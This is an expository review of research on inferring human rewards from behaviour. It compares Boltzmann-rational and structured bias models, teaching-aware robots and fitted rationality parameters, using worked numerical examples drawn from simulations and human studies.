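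A designer who chose a human model by its predictive accuracy would therefore have made the worst possible choice, because the best predictor inferred rewards that were almost useless. The worst predictor inferred the best rewards for noise-free people. Steinhardt's proposal to require good predictions in situations beyond the observed ones would not have prevented this, because the predictions were already tested with the walls moved. The network predicted well when combined with its own inferred rewards, but those rewards were useless to a different planner.

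### Removing the planner

Shah said in the interview he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. One possible reason is that both learned planners relied on the same imperfect network. *Supervised Reward Inference* used the benchmark again in 2025 to test a method that has no planner. One part of its network condenses a set of demonstrations into a summary of the task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. The network is trained by correcting these predictions on tasks with known rewards.

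The method scored close to the ceiling on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. It also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks, where it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor. This suggests that much of the loss in the 2019 experiment came from the planning network and not from learning about biased people as such. The method doesn't help a system that has no known rewards, which was the situation the near-optimal start was meant to address.

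*Supervised Reward Inference* includes a proof that, with enough data, the method becomes as accurate as any method could be if the people it is used on behave like those in the training data. Shah and colleagues' first method similarly assumes that a person plans in the same way on every task. They call this assumption very strong because people have different habits for different tasks. A system trained on how people play a game may therefore have learned little about how they plan their savings.

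Rewards can also be known in experiments with real people. Filan mentioned a design in which economists pay people in lottery tickets. If people care only about whether they win, two tickets are worth twice as much to them as one, whereas $200 may not be worth twice as much as $100.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues make the strongest case for structured models in the simulation literature. The equation for optimal planning that they alter is known as the Bellman equation:

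value now = the maximum over actions of the average of (reward + γ × value of the next situation)

The average runs over the possible results of an action, weighted by their probabilities. The full list of changes is:

| Part of the equation | Change | Human tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | An average that favours better actions, by an amount set by β | Random error |
| Probabilities | Raise each to the power n and rescale | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
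| Probabilities | Multiply each by exp(ω × value of the result) and rescale | Optimism, or pessimism if ω is negative |
| Reward | Shrink large gains and losses, and multiply losses by c | Loss aversion |
| Reward plus future value | Give more weight to the largest single reward | Judging an experience by its peak |
| Discount factor | Lower γ | Short-sightedness |
| Number of steps planned | Stop after h steps | Short-sightedness with a fixed horizon |
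| Discounting | Divide by a factor that grows with future value | Hyperbolic discounting |

For example, if a step on ice has a 20% chance of going wrong, someone with n = 2 acts as if the chance were 6%. A single number sets the strength of each bias, so the experimenters could vary the type of bias and its strength separately.

They tested these biases in 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 actions from each starting point and calculated the exact probability of every candidate, which avoided the approximation error that had affected Shah and colleagues' work. The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who ignored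 the behaviour and treated all 64 candidates as equally likely would score 4.16.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Chan and colleagues first gave the observer the correct human model, including the exact size of the bias. Every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the observer learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

They prove why this can happen with an example like the soup and the sandwich. A perfectly rational person orders soup every time, whether it is worth slightly more or far more than the sandwich. A Boltzmann-rational person orders soup more reliably as the gap grows, so how often they mistakenly order the sandwich indicates how large the gap is. In the experiments, optimistic people were the most informative, followed by people who believed they had very little control, and then by Boltzmann-rational people with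 β = 10. Boltzmann rationality, the standard simple model, therefore already describes people who are more informative than perfect planners.

Short-sightedness can help in the same way. In a small gridworld, a perfect planner always walked around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whatever the smaller one was worth. A person who planned only five steps ahead went to the smaller, nearer reward unless it was worth nothing, so their route showed whether that reward had any value.

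Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated driving task, where a driver had to merge between two cars and an observer had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed half of the information needed to identify the weight, while those who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none because they merged in much the same way at every weight. The researchers suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

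These results show what an observer could gain from a perfect model of a bias, but not how to get one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an observer needs a precise model of people's biases to benefit from them.

### When the standard model was worse than no inference

The second set of experiments gave the observer a wrong model. When the observer assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, the log loss rose so much that ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior could be better. This increase was much larger than any difference in log loss between correctly modelled biases.

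In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A Boltzmann-rational person would do this only if the nearby reward were not much smaller, so the observer concludes that the two are worth about the same.

Chan and colleagues then tested models with the right type of bias but the wrong size. In many cases these still gave a much lower log loss than the Boltzmann-rational model. They also swapped two forms of short-sightedness, assuming a fixed horizon for people who had a low discount factor and vice versa. Both mistaken models did better than the Boltzmann-rational one. A designer who knows that people are short-sighted may therefore not need to know exactly which form it takes.

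The baseline in these comparisons, a Boltzmann-rational observer, was weaker than it could have been because it always used β = 10. Suppose, for example, that there are two possible reward functions, equally likely at first. Under the true one, option A is worth 0.5 less than B, and under the other, A is worth 0.5 more. If a bias makes someone choose A twice, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward function by exp(0.5 × β). With β = 10, the two choices raise the odds to about 22,000 to 1 and the log loss from 0.69 to 10. With β = 1, the odds stay below 3 to 1 and the log loss rises to 1.3.

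Both cases mislead the observer, but most of the damage with β = 10 comes from overconfidence. As β approaches zero, the log loss approaches the prior's, so a simple model with a low enough β cannot do much worse than no inference. The model would still be simple if β were fitted, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between the models would then remain.

The structured models were also tested under easier conditions than a designer would face. The observer never assumed loss aversion for someone who was short-sighted, or a bias for someone who had none, and each person had only one bias. The observer also never had to estimate the size of a bias together with the reward. The findings therefore support adding a bias term when there is good independent evidence for the type of bias, but they provide little evidence about adding one based on a guess.

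Shah and colleagues attributed the small benefit in their experiment to their planning network being more brittle than exact planning. Chan and colleagues mention this explanation in a footnote, and say their own comparison measures how much improvement is possible. The two experiments also used different scores. Shah and colleagues' score barely penalised a wrong reward if it left the best square in place, whereas log loss penalises any confident error, even one that would not change what a system does.

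### Options the person never considered

A person may also choose well among the options they notice but miss others. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't see a cheaper, larger pack in a dull one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

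Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four 20×20 gridworlds with lava, a goal and a cost or benefit for each step taken. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their own set of options, and the robot assumed a different set. The researchers measured regret, the true reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. They ran 24 cases of each kind of error:

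| Options the robot assumed | Was the best route open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's, and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's, and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's, and others | No | 2.059 |

Negative regret means that the wrong assumption happened to help. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the wrong assumption usually didn't change what the robot did. The mean of 2.059 comes from a few cases with very high regret, and the worst, at 24.7, accounts for half of it.

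The disasters happen when the person picks the best of several bad options and the robot knows only about better alternatives. Suppose the shopper saw the flashy pack and a stale one, and chose the flashy one. If the robot doesn't know about the stale pack but assumes the shopper saw the cheap one, the shopper seems to have chosen the worst peanuts available. In one simulated case, the robot concluded that the person wanted to walk through as much lava as possible for as long as possible.

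Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel out on average. If the person would choose the same option from either of two sets, swapping the real set and the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. Most real errors probably don't cancel this way, because designers are more likely to list options people overlook than to miss options people consider.

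They suggest assuming, when in doubt, that the person considered a large set of options. This favours the simpler human model, in which the person considered everything. The assumption reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, as the peanut example shows. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered this route too, and its regret was 0.666.

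The results also show that correcting for inattention is risky. A designer who starts with a large set and removes the options that people supposedly overlook may remove some they did consider and keep some they didn't. If the best option is one the person never saw, this moves the robot from a type of error with a mean regret of 0.228 to one with a mean regret of 2.059.

A designer could instead try to estimate what people overlook. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who each paid attention to a few objects and planned as if the others did not exist. Drivers chose the objects by weighing the benefit of a better plan against the effort of tracking more of them, but each also had tendencies to notice or ignore traffic cones, ice and parked cars. The observer knew the rewards and had to infer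 these tendencies from 125 trips by each of 1,000 drivers.

The observer could estimate the tendency to ignore cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a cone carried a small penalty, but hitting a parked car ended the trip. Drivers therefore had such a strong reason to watch for parked cars that a tendency to ignore them seldom affected their driving. This suggests that a bias that could have serious consequences may be hard to estimate from ordinary behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues gave the observer the rewards and the correct form of the model, so estimating the biases and rewards together would be harder.

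### People who are still learning

The simulated people described so far all planned in the same way throughout. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated people who improved with experience. Each person estimated how good each action was, chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities based on these estimates, and updated the estimates after each attempt.

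People who are still learning can be more informative than experts. In one example, two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the buttons make no difference and presses either one, which reveals nothing about which fruit the expert prefers. A learner who gets an apple tends to press the same button again if they like it and switch if they don't. These choices reveal the learner's preference, even though the learner is wrong to think the choice of button matters.

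Giles and Chan then tested wrong models in a 5×5 gridworld with 25 possible reward functions. When an observer treated a learner as an expert, the probability it assigned to the true reward function barely rose from the initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. An observer who treated an expert as a learner did about as badly. In this second case, added structure did harm, because the standard simple model was exactly right for the expert, and modelling a learning process that wasn't there made almost all of the data useless.

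Getting the details of the learning process wrong mattered less. Each simulated learner had a setting from 0 to 1 for how far it relied on the rewards it eventually received rather than on its current estimates of later rewards. For a learner set at 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. Only the most extreme mismatches were about as bad as ignoring learning. As in Chan and colleagues' experiments, assuming the right type of structure with the wrong size was often good enough. Here, though, assuming the wrong type was no better than the simple model's mistake.

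*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* contains a theorem that is more favourable to simple models. It applies to people who choose Boltzmann-rationally given their current estimates of the values, if those estimates approach the true values quickly enough. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and converts the frequencies into values with the Boltzmann formula, as if the person were not learning. The average error still shrinks towards zero as the record grows, provided β is known and the person keeps trying every option.

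Suppose a newcomer chooses between soup and a sandwich at random for 25 lunches, then discovers that soup is worth 1 more and orders it 73% of the time from then on. The simple calculation gives a gap of 0.47 after 50 lunches and 0.97 after 1,000. Giles and Chan's result doesn't contradict the theorem, because their learners made a limited number of attempts and were not guaranteed to explore enough to discover the true values.

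The theorem fails for a broader class of learners, who are only guaranteed to make fewer costly mistakes over time. Someone in this class may order soup at every lunch whether they love soup or like every dish equally. The observer can learn which option is good enough to keep choosing, but not how the others compare with it.

When Giles and Chan's observer treated a learner as an expert, its inferences were worst at the start and improved as the learner's behaviour settled. They take this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them. Rehearsal makes people's behaviour fit the expert model better, so the designer doesn't have to model the learning.

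## Human demonstrations read by a simple and by a richer model

An experimenter can give real people a known reward function by paying them for points in a game, and then check whether a system recovers that function from their moves. Milli and Dragan (2019) used such data in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* to compare the Boltzmann-rational model with a structured model that allows for teaching. Teaching raises the same problem as a bias, even though it is not an error, because people who teach depart systematically from the behaviour that would earn them the most reward.

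### Walking on the grass

Suppose a robot has to learn whether it may walk on some grass. It knows that the pavement is allowed, and it watches a person walk to a place that both routes reach equally fast. Milli and Dragan distinguish two kinds of people and two kinds of robots:

- A literal human pursues the reward and ignores the robot. If the grass is allowed, this person walks on it half the time.
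- A pedagogic human chooses the route that best informs a literal robot. If the grass is allowed, this person always walks on it.
- A literal robot assumes that the person is literal.
- A pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

If the grass is forbidden, both people take the pavement, so the two robots differ only in what they conclude from a walk on the pavement. If both start with even odds that the grass is allowed, the literal robot lowers that probability to one third, since a literal person might have taken the pavement anyway. The pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. If the grass is allowed and a literal person just happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot is certain of something false. A literal robot watching a teacher makes a milder mistake, because it is only less sure than it could be.

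### The three-line proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the second kind of mismatch is never worse than the first. Person and robot share a payoff U, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference, and the proof chains three inequalities:

1. U(pedagogic human, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic human, literal robot), because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human.
2. U(pedagogic human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, literal robot), because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does.
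3. U(literal human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, pedagogic robot), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human.

The second and third lines together show that a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The proof allows people to be irrational in any way, as long as their attempt to teach doesn't make things worse. Its requirement for the robots is much stricter, since each must respond perfectly to the kind of person it assumes.

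In the grass example, the robot's error can be scored as the average squared difference between its final probability and the truth, if the grass is allowed half the time:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.056 | 0 |
| Literal human | 0.167 | 0.25 |

A designer can choose the robot but not the person, so the useful comparison is between columns. The literal robot has the lower worst-case error (0.167 against 0.25), and the proof guarantees this in every such game. The proof doesn't guarantee a lower average error, and with these numbers the pedagogic robot has the lower average when more than 60% of people teach.

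### The test with real people

The demonstrations came from an experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty people moved a marker across a small grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were dangerous and played one round with each reward function. Half of them played only for their own points. The other half also heard that a partner would watch their moves without seeing the points and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus. Two records were incomplete, which left 29 people in each group and 464 demonstrations.

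The people asked to teach took detours across several safe colours and looped back and forth between safe tiles. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to both robots. Each robot started with equal probabilities on the eight reward functions and finally guessed the most probable one, so a random guess would be right one time in eight. The literal robot used the Boltzmann-rational model. The pedagogic robot used a model from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). In that model, people value the points they earn plus a bonus whenever a literal observer's belief in the true reward function rises. Ho and colleagues had chosen the model's parameters so that its simulated paths looked like human ones.

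As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were only playing, and significantly worse than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The pedagogic robot should also do best when people teach, according to the theorem, but there the literal robot did slightly better. The difference was not significant, but even a tie is surprising, because the pedagogic model predicted these people's moves better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. Its failure to do so with real people must therefore come from differences between the model and the way people teach.

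### What the teachers did differently

One possibility is that some people who were asked to teach simply played. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were only playing, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest played, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

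They also tried a mixture in which a person follows the pedagogic model at each step with probability α and the literal model otherwise. The value that best fitted the whole group was α = 0.5, and the pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time with simulated people who had that value. When each simulated person instead had the α that best fitted one of the real participants, accuracy fell back to 90%. These individual values tended to cluster into two groups, so the group value described few of the participants.

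But individual variation doesn't explain the whole result. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that neither mixture includes. Ho and colleagues' 2016 paper gives an example from a simpler experiment, in which people showed a partner which of three goals was the right one. People who were showing took more swerving paths to one of the goals than people who were not, although the pedagogic model predicted no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal a direct approach to that goal.

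Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot the mixture model and tested it on the real demonstrations. The robot's inferences did not improve, even though the mixture model predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model.

One clue to why is that a mixture with only 1% of one model fitted far better than the other model alone. Each pure model probably gives almost no probability to some of the moves people made, and such moves sharply lower the log-likelihood. If a model gives a move a probability of one in a million, mixing in 1% of a model that gives it 0.3 cuts that move's negative log-likelihood from 13.8 to 5.8. The fit improves greatly, but the robot may learn nothing new about which colours are safe.

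### Better prediction with worse inference

Milli and Dragan then prove that a human model with higher predictive accuracy can have lower inferential accuracy. Their example has two possible reward functions, A and B, and three possible actions. The record contains nine observations, each of a single action by someone whose reward function is known, and two models compete to explain it:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
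|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed under A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times observed under B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, probability under A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, probability under B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, probability under A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, probability under B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. Model 2 agrees with it about A but reverses the two probabilities under B. To measure predictive accuracy, multiply the probabilities that each model gives to the nine actions:

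- Model 1: (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ = 0.0033
- Model 2: (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ = 0.0008

Model 1 predicts the record four times better. To measure inferential accuracy, hide the reward functions, start with even odds on A and B, and multiply the probabilities that each model gives to the true reward function after seeing each action. Under both models, action 1 proves that the reward function is A and action 3 proves that it is B, so only the three cases of action 2 matter. Model 1 considers action 2 equally likely under A and B, so it gives the truth a probability of 1/2 each time. Model 2 considers it twice as likely under B, so it gives the truth 1/3 in the one case where the answer is A and 2/3 in the two cases where it is B:

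- Model 1: (1/2)³ = 0.125
- Model 2: (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148

The model that predicts worse makes better inferences. The paper prints the second product as (1/3) × (2/3)³, or 0.099, which would contradict the claim. But the record contains only two cases of action 2 under B, so the exponent should be 2 and the claim holds.

The reversal happens because two errors offset each other. Six of the nine observations come from people with reward function B, but the calculation starts from even odds, which gives B too little weight. Model 2 wrongly associates action 2 with B, and this compensates for the low starting odds. If the observer starts with the correct odds of two to one in favour of B, model 1 scores 0.148 and model 2 scores 0.128, and the better predictor also infers values better.

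Even with correct starting odds, such reversals can happen when both models are wrong. In an invented example, half the customers at a canteen prefer doughnuts and half prefer salad. They choose the food they prefer 80% of the time, and 90% of them take a coffee whichever food they prefer. One model has the correct probabilities for food but puts the chance of taking coffee at 50%. Another has the correct probability for coffee but treats every food choice as random. The second model predicts better, because on average it gives a record of ten lunches nearly six times the probability that the first model does, but it can't be used to infer what a customer prefers. Predictive accuracy depends on every detail of behaviour, including details that don't help to infer the reward function because they are equally likely under all of the candidates. Many steps in a looping path across coloured tiles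 may be as uninformative as the coffee.

### How this fits with a ceiling on the error

These results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' theorem, even though it limits the error in the inferred reward in proportion to the human model's predictive error. The limit also depends on c, a constant that measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. In the canteen example, the model with random food choices has about half the predictive error of its rival, but it gives every lunch the same probability whatever the customer prefers. Its c is therefore zero, and its limit is infinite. A change to a human model can lower both the predictive error and c, so a designer who tracks only the predictive error can be misled.

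Milli and Dragan's example with nine observations falls outside the theorem for a different reason. The theorem assumes that the observer has no prior and picks the best-fitting reward, and that one reward fits best. After a single instance of action 2, A and B fit equally well under model 1, so the prior decides between them. If the observer saw the same person act many times, action 1 or action 3 would soon appear and distinguish A from B under either model.

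The two experiments with real people also changed the human model in different ways. In Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander test, every change moved the model towards the players' own recorded behaviour. Milli and Dragan mixed two models, neither of which copied the people who gave the demonstrations. This is closer to what a designer does when adding a bias term.

### The same demonstrations shown to people

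Milli and Dragan's result with real people comes from 58 participants, one grid and one model of teaching with hand-picked parameters. The participants were assigned simple goals that they could convey by stepping on the right colours. The result is good evidence that this model of teaching was fragile, but much weaker evidence about models of teaching in general.

Ho and colleagues' own use of the data is more favourable to the richer interpretation. In the 2018 paper, and at greater length in Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), *Communication in Action*, they showed the 464 demonstrations to new participants, each of whom watched one and judged which colours were safe. Some observers learned that the demonstrator knew about them and was trying to show them the safe colours. This multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.14, a small but statistically significant gain. Simulated observers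 given the demonstrations showed the same general pattern.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Milli and Dragan's robots had to get all three colours right, while Ho and colleagues scored each colour separately. But the gain among human observers is hard to attribute to a better model of the demonstrator, because it was not significantly different when the demonstrators had only been playing. In that case the assumption of teaching was false and should have done harm. The instruction may simply have made observers pay more attention.

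Changing the demonstrator's behaviour had a larger effect than changing the observer's assumptions. Demonstrations by people asked to teach raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.5. In 2016, Ho and colleagues found a similar benefit with a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumes people are literal. It recovered the rewards more accurately from teachers than from players. A designer can keep the simple model and still get this benefit by telling people that a system is learning from them. Milli and Dragan suggest related work on robots that people find easier to teach.

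### Later work on literal and pragmatic interpretation

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to Milli and Dragan that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks and will each add one more. The thin shape (the names here are invented) needs one block at the side and one on top, and the wide shape needs two at the side. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that they do. The person's best signal is to put a block at the side, but a literal person who wanted the thin shape would do the same half the time. The literal robot therefore raises the probability to at most 0.33, however reliably it assumes people choose correct moves, and builds the thin shape.

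Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot pragmatic if it assumes the person is signalling. Such a robot interprets the same move differently. It reasons that someone who wanted the thin shape would have put the block on top, because a block there can't be part of the wide shape. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, and completes it. The person can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first.

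The same numbers also illustrate Milli and Dragan's warning. If people are literal and want the wide shape 20% of the time, the literal robot builds the wrong shape in 20% of cases. The pragmatic robot builds the wrong one in 40%, because it misinterprets half of the people who want the thin shape. If people do signal, the pragmatic robot is never wrong and the literal robot is still wrong 20% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that control matters even when the model of the person is inaccurate, since a responsive robot gives people a way to get what they want. That argument is good where people can see what the robot does and learn to steer it, but weaker for a system that infers values from old records, because the people who produced them cannot adapt. Their evidence is proofs and a simulated example, so whether people would learn the signals is an open question.

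Added structure has helped with language in a test on real people. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, assigned people preferences about flights and had them ask a partner for the flight they wanted over repeated rounds. A request for "the JetBlue flight" identifies a flight, and it also suggests that the speaker cares more about the airline than the price. A model that used only the chosen flight picked the best of three new flights 52.8% of the time. A model that used only what the words suggest about preferences did so 57.8% of the time, and one that combined the two did so 59.1% of the time. All three figures come from the 91 games in which the human players had communicated best, so they may be higher than they would be across all games.

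The richer model did better than the two simpler models it combines because it used an additional source of evidence, whereas a bias term fitted to the same choices adds none. Lin and colleagues also tried adding another layer of reasoning, in which speakers choose their words to shape the listener's beliefs about their preferences, and found no improvement. Variation mattered here, as it did among the teachers, because some requests described general preferences and others only the flight at hand. A system that always knew which of the two simpler models to trust in each round would have reached 62.9%.

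In language, literal interpretation can be the riskier choice. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) reports simulations in which learners inferred a language from speakers who left things unsaid and relied on context. Learners who took these speakers literally struggled, while learners with a model of the speaker did significantly better. This may differ from the grass example because a teacher on the grass also behaves as a literal person might, so a literal observer only learns too little. A speaker who leaves things unsaid may lead a literal learner to the wrong meaning.

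*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) found the opposite mismatch when it tested language models on incomplete instructions from two speakers. One speaker expected listeners to fill the gaps from context, and the other meant the instructions literally. After feedback suggested that filling the literal speaker's gaps was likely to be wrong, Claude still did so in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. Claude filled the gaps at the same rate for both speakers. In a related experiment, some people also kept filling the gaps but became less confident, while others began to vary their interpretations.

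## Robot studies that vary the model of the person

A robot that works alongside someone has to predict what the person will do, learn what they want, or both. Researchers can keep the robot and task fixed and change only the model of the person, but their studies measure different things. Some check the inferred reward function, either by comparing it with the true one or by letting a planner act on it. Others tell the robot what the person wants and check how well it predicts or cooperates. Only the first kind tests value inference directly, because a robot can cooperate well with someone even when it is wrong about their values.

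### Fitting β

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues tested the smallest addition to the standard model, a fitted β, on a 10×10 grid of tiles in four colours. A reward function gave each colour a value, and the robot calculated the probability of each of 1,000 candidate functions. All the candidates had the same overall size, so a change in scale could not be mistaken for a change in β.

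The simulated people demonstrated routes, chose between two routes, or decided when to stop a moving robot. The robot first estimated β for each kind of feedback, using five examples for each of four known reward functions. It then inferred an unknown reward function from five more examples. For comparison, a default robot assumed β = 1, and an "oracle" had the correct human model. The score was regret, which is 0 for a robot that does as well as if it knew the true rewards and 1 for a robot that does no better than moving at random.

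When people chose very noisily, the robot with a fitted β did much better than the default robot and about as well as the oracle. When people were more reliable than the default robot assumed, underestimating β had little effect on its regret. Overestimating β therefore did much more harm than underestimating it.

The soup and the sandwich show why. Suppose soup is worth 1 more to someone whose true β is 1, and this person orders soup seven times and the sandwich three times. A robot is deciding between the true gap and no gap at all:

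| β the robot assumes | Chance of soup if the gap is 1 | Odds after ten lunches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.4 to 1 in favour of the true gap |
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 to 1 in favour of the true gap |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3,400 to 1 against the true gap |

With β = 5, the robot expects this person to order a sandwich about once in 150 lunches, so after three sandwich orders it nearly rules out the person's true preference. With β = 0.2, its estimate moves slowly toward that preference.

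Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that underestimating β is safe when the person never makes mistakes, because the true reward function then always fits best. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim doesn't hold in general. For example, ten orders of soup fit a value gap of 3 better than the true gap of 1. It is true, however, that if the person picks the best of n options, that choice has a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward function, whatever β the robot assumes. If the person picks a worse option by mistake, the probability of that choice is at most exp(−β × the value lost), which approaches zero as β grows.

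In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) apply similar caution to the options a person had, and propose that the robot underestimate them. A perfectly rational person's choice rules out a reward function only if another available option would have scored higher under it. A robot that assumes fewer options therefore rules out fewer reward functions. Freedman and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice, which is to assume a large set of options when in doubt, but in their simulations leaving out real options did little harm unless the robot also added false ones.

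### Systematic errors and a fitted β

Chan and colleagues left open how well a Boltzmann-rational model with a fitted β would work for biased people. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with three of the same biases. Fitting β to demonstrations lowered regret for short-sighted people and for people who focus on the most intense moment of an experience, but made no difference for optimists.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were both short-sighted and focused on extremes. The default robot had a regret of 0.37, compared with 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle. Fitting β alone seems to have provided most of the benefit of modelling both biases exactly, although standard errors of about 0.1 make the proportion uncertain.

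The β that best fits an optimist varies with the reward function, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks may be wrong for the next task. Strong optimists also behave in ways that no reward function explains well at any β. Inference can also be poor when the model fits well. The Boltzmann-rational model closely matched the behaviour of very short-sighted people, with much the same β across reward functions, yet the fitted robot did worse than the oracle. All the candidate reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well, and the robot could distinguish them only by using the correct bias term.

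The comparison also depends on the default value of β. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.5, the default robot came closer to the fitted one with short-sighted people, and when they raised it to 5, the default robot fell further behind. Some of the benefit of fitting β therefore comes from making the robot less confident. The experiments show what correct structure can add to a fitted β, but they don't test the risk a designer faces of giving the robot a wrong bias term.

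### Choosing what to ask

β also tells a robot which kind of feedback to request. A demonstration is a choice among many routes, and a very noisy person will often pick one that reveals little. A well-chosen comparison leaves out the uninformative routes. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons taught the robot more when β was low and demonstrations taught it more when β was high, even if people were equally reliable at both.

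A robot can avoid some biases without modelling them by asking people to compare finished routes instead of demonstrating their own. Someone with false beliefs about how a marker moves may demonstrate poor routes, but can still judge two finished routes correctly because they don't have to predict how the marker will move.

Seven people then tried the grid with assigned reward functions. They demonstrated routes with the arrow keys at six moves a second, and the marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing, but they had unlimited time for comparisons. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The robot inferred each reward function using a β fitted on the other four.

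Fitting β significantly improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). These 35 trials come from only seven people, so the p-values are too low if the test treated the trials as independent. The interface also caused many of the slips. The study is good evidence that fitting β helps when people are clumsy under time pressure, but weaker evidence about biases that people bring to a task.

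### A low β as a warning

So far, β has described the person, but it can also show that the robot's list of possible goals is incomplete. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. The arm has a list of features, such as its height above the table, and treats each push as a request to change how much weight it gives them.

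Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot's list doesn't include distance from people. If the push also happens to lower the arm, a standard robot learns to carry cups closer to the table. Yet someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed straight down. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the push with the smallest one that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

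β = k ÷ (2 × (effort of the push − effort of the smallest equivalent push))

Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of joints the push can act on, which is seven for this arm. For example, if a push takes an effort of 10 in invented units and the smallest equivalent push takes 9, β is 3.5 and the push looks deliberate. If the smallest equivalent push takes only 1, β is 0.39 and the person probably wanted something else. The robot converts β into a probability that the push concerned a listed feature, and learns less from the push when that probability is low.

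To calibrate this, the researchers recorded 12 people pushing the arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. They then analysed the recordings several times with different features on the robot's list, so the same push could be relevant in one analysis and irrelevant in another. β was close to zero for irrelevant pushes and significantly higher for relevant ones.

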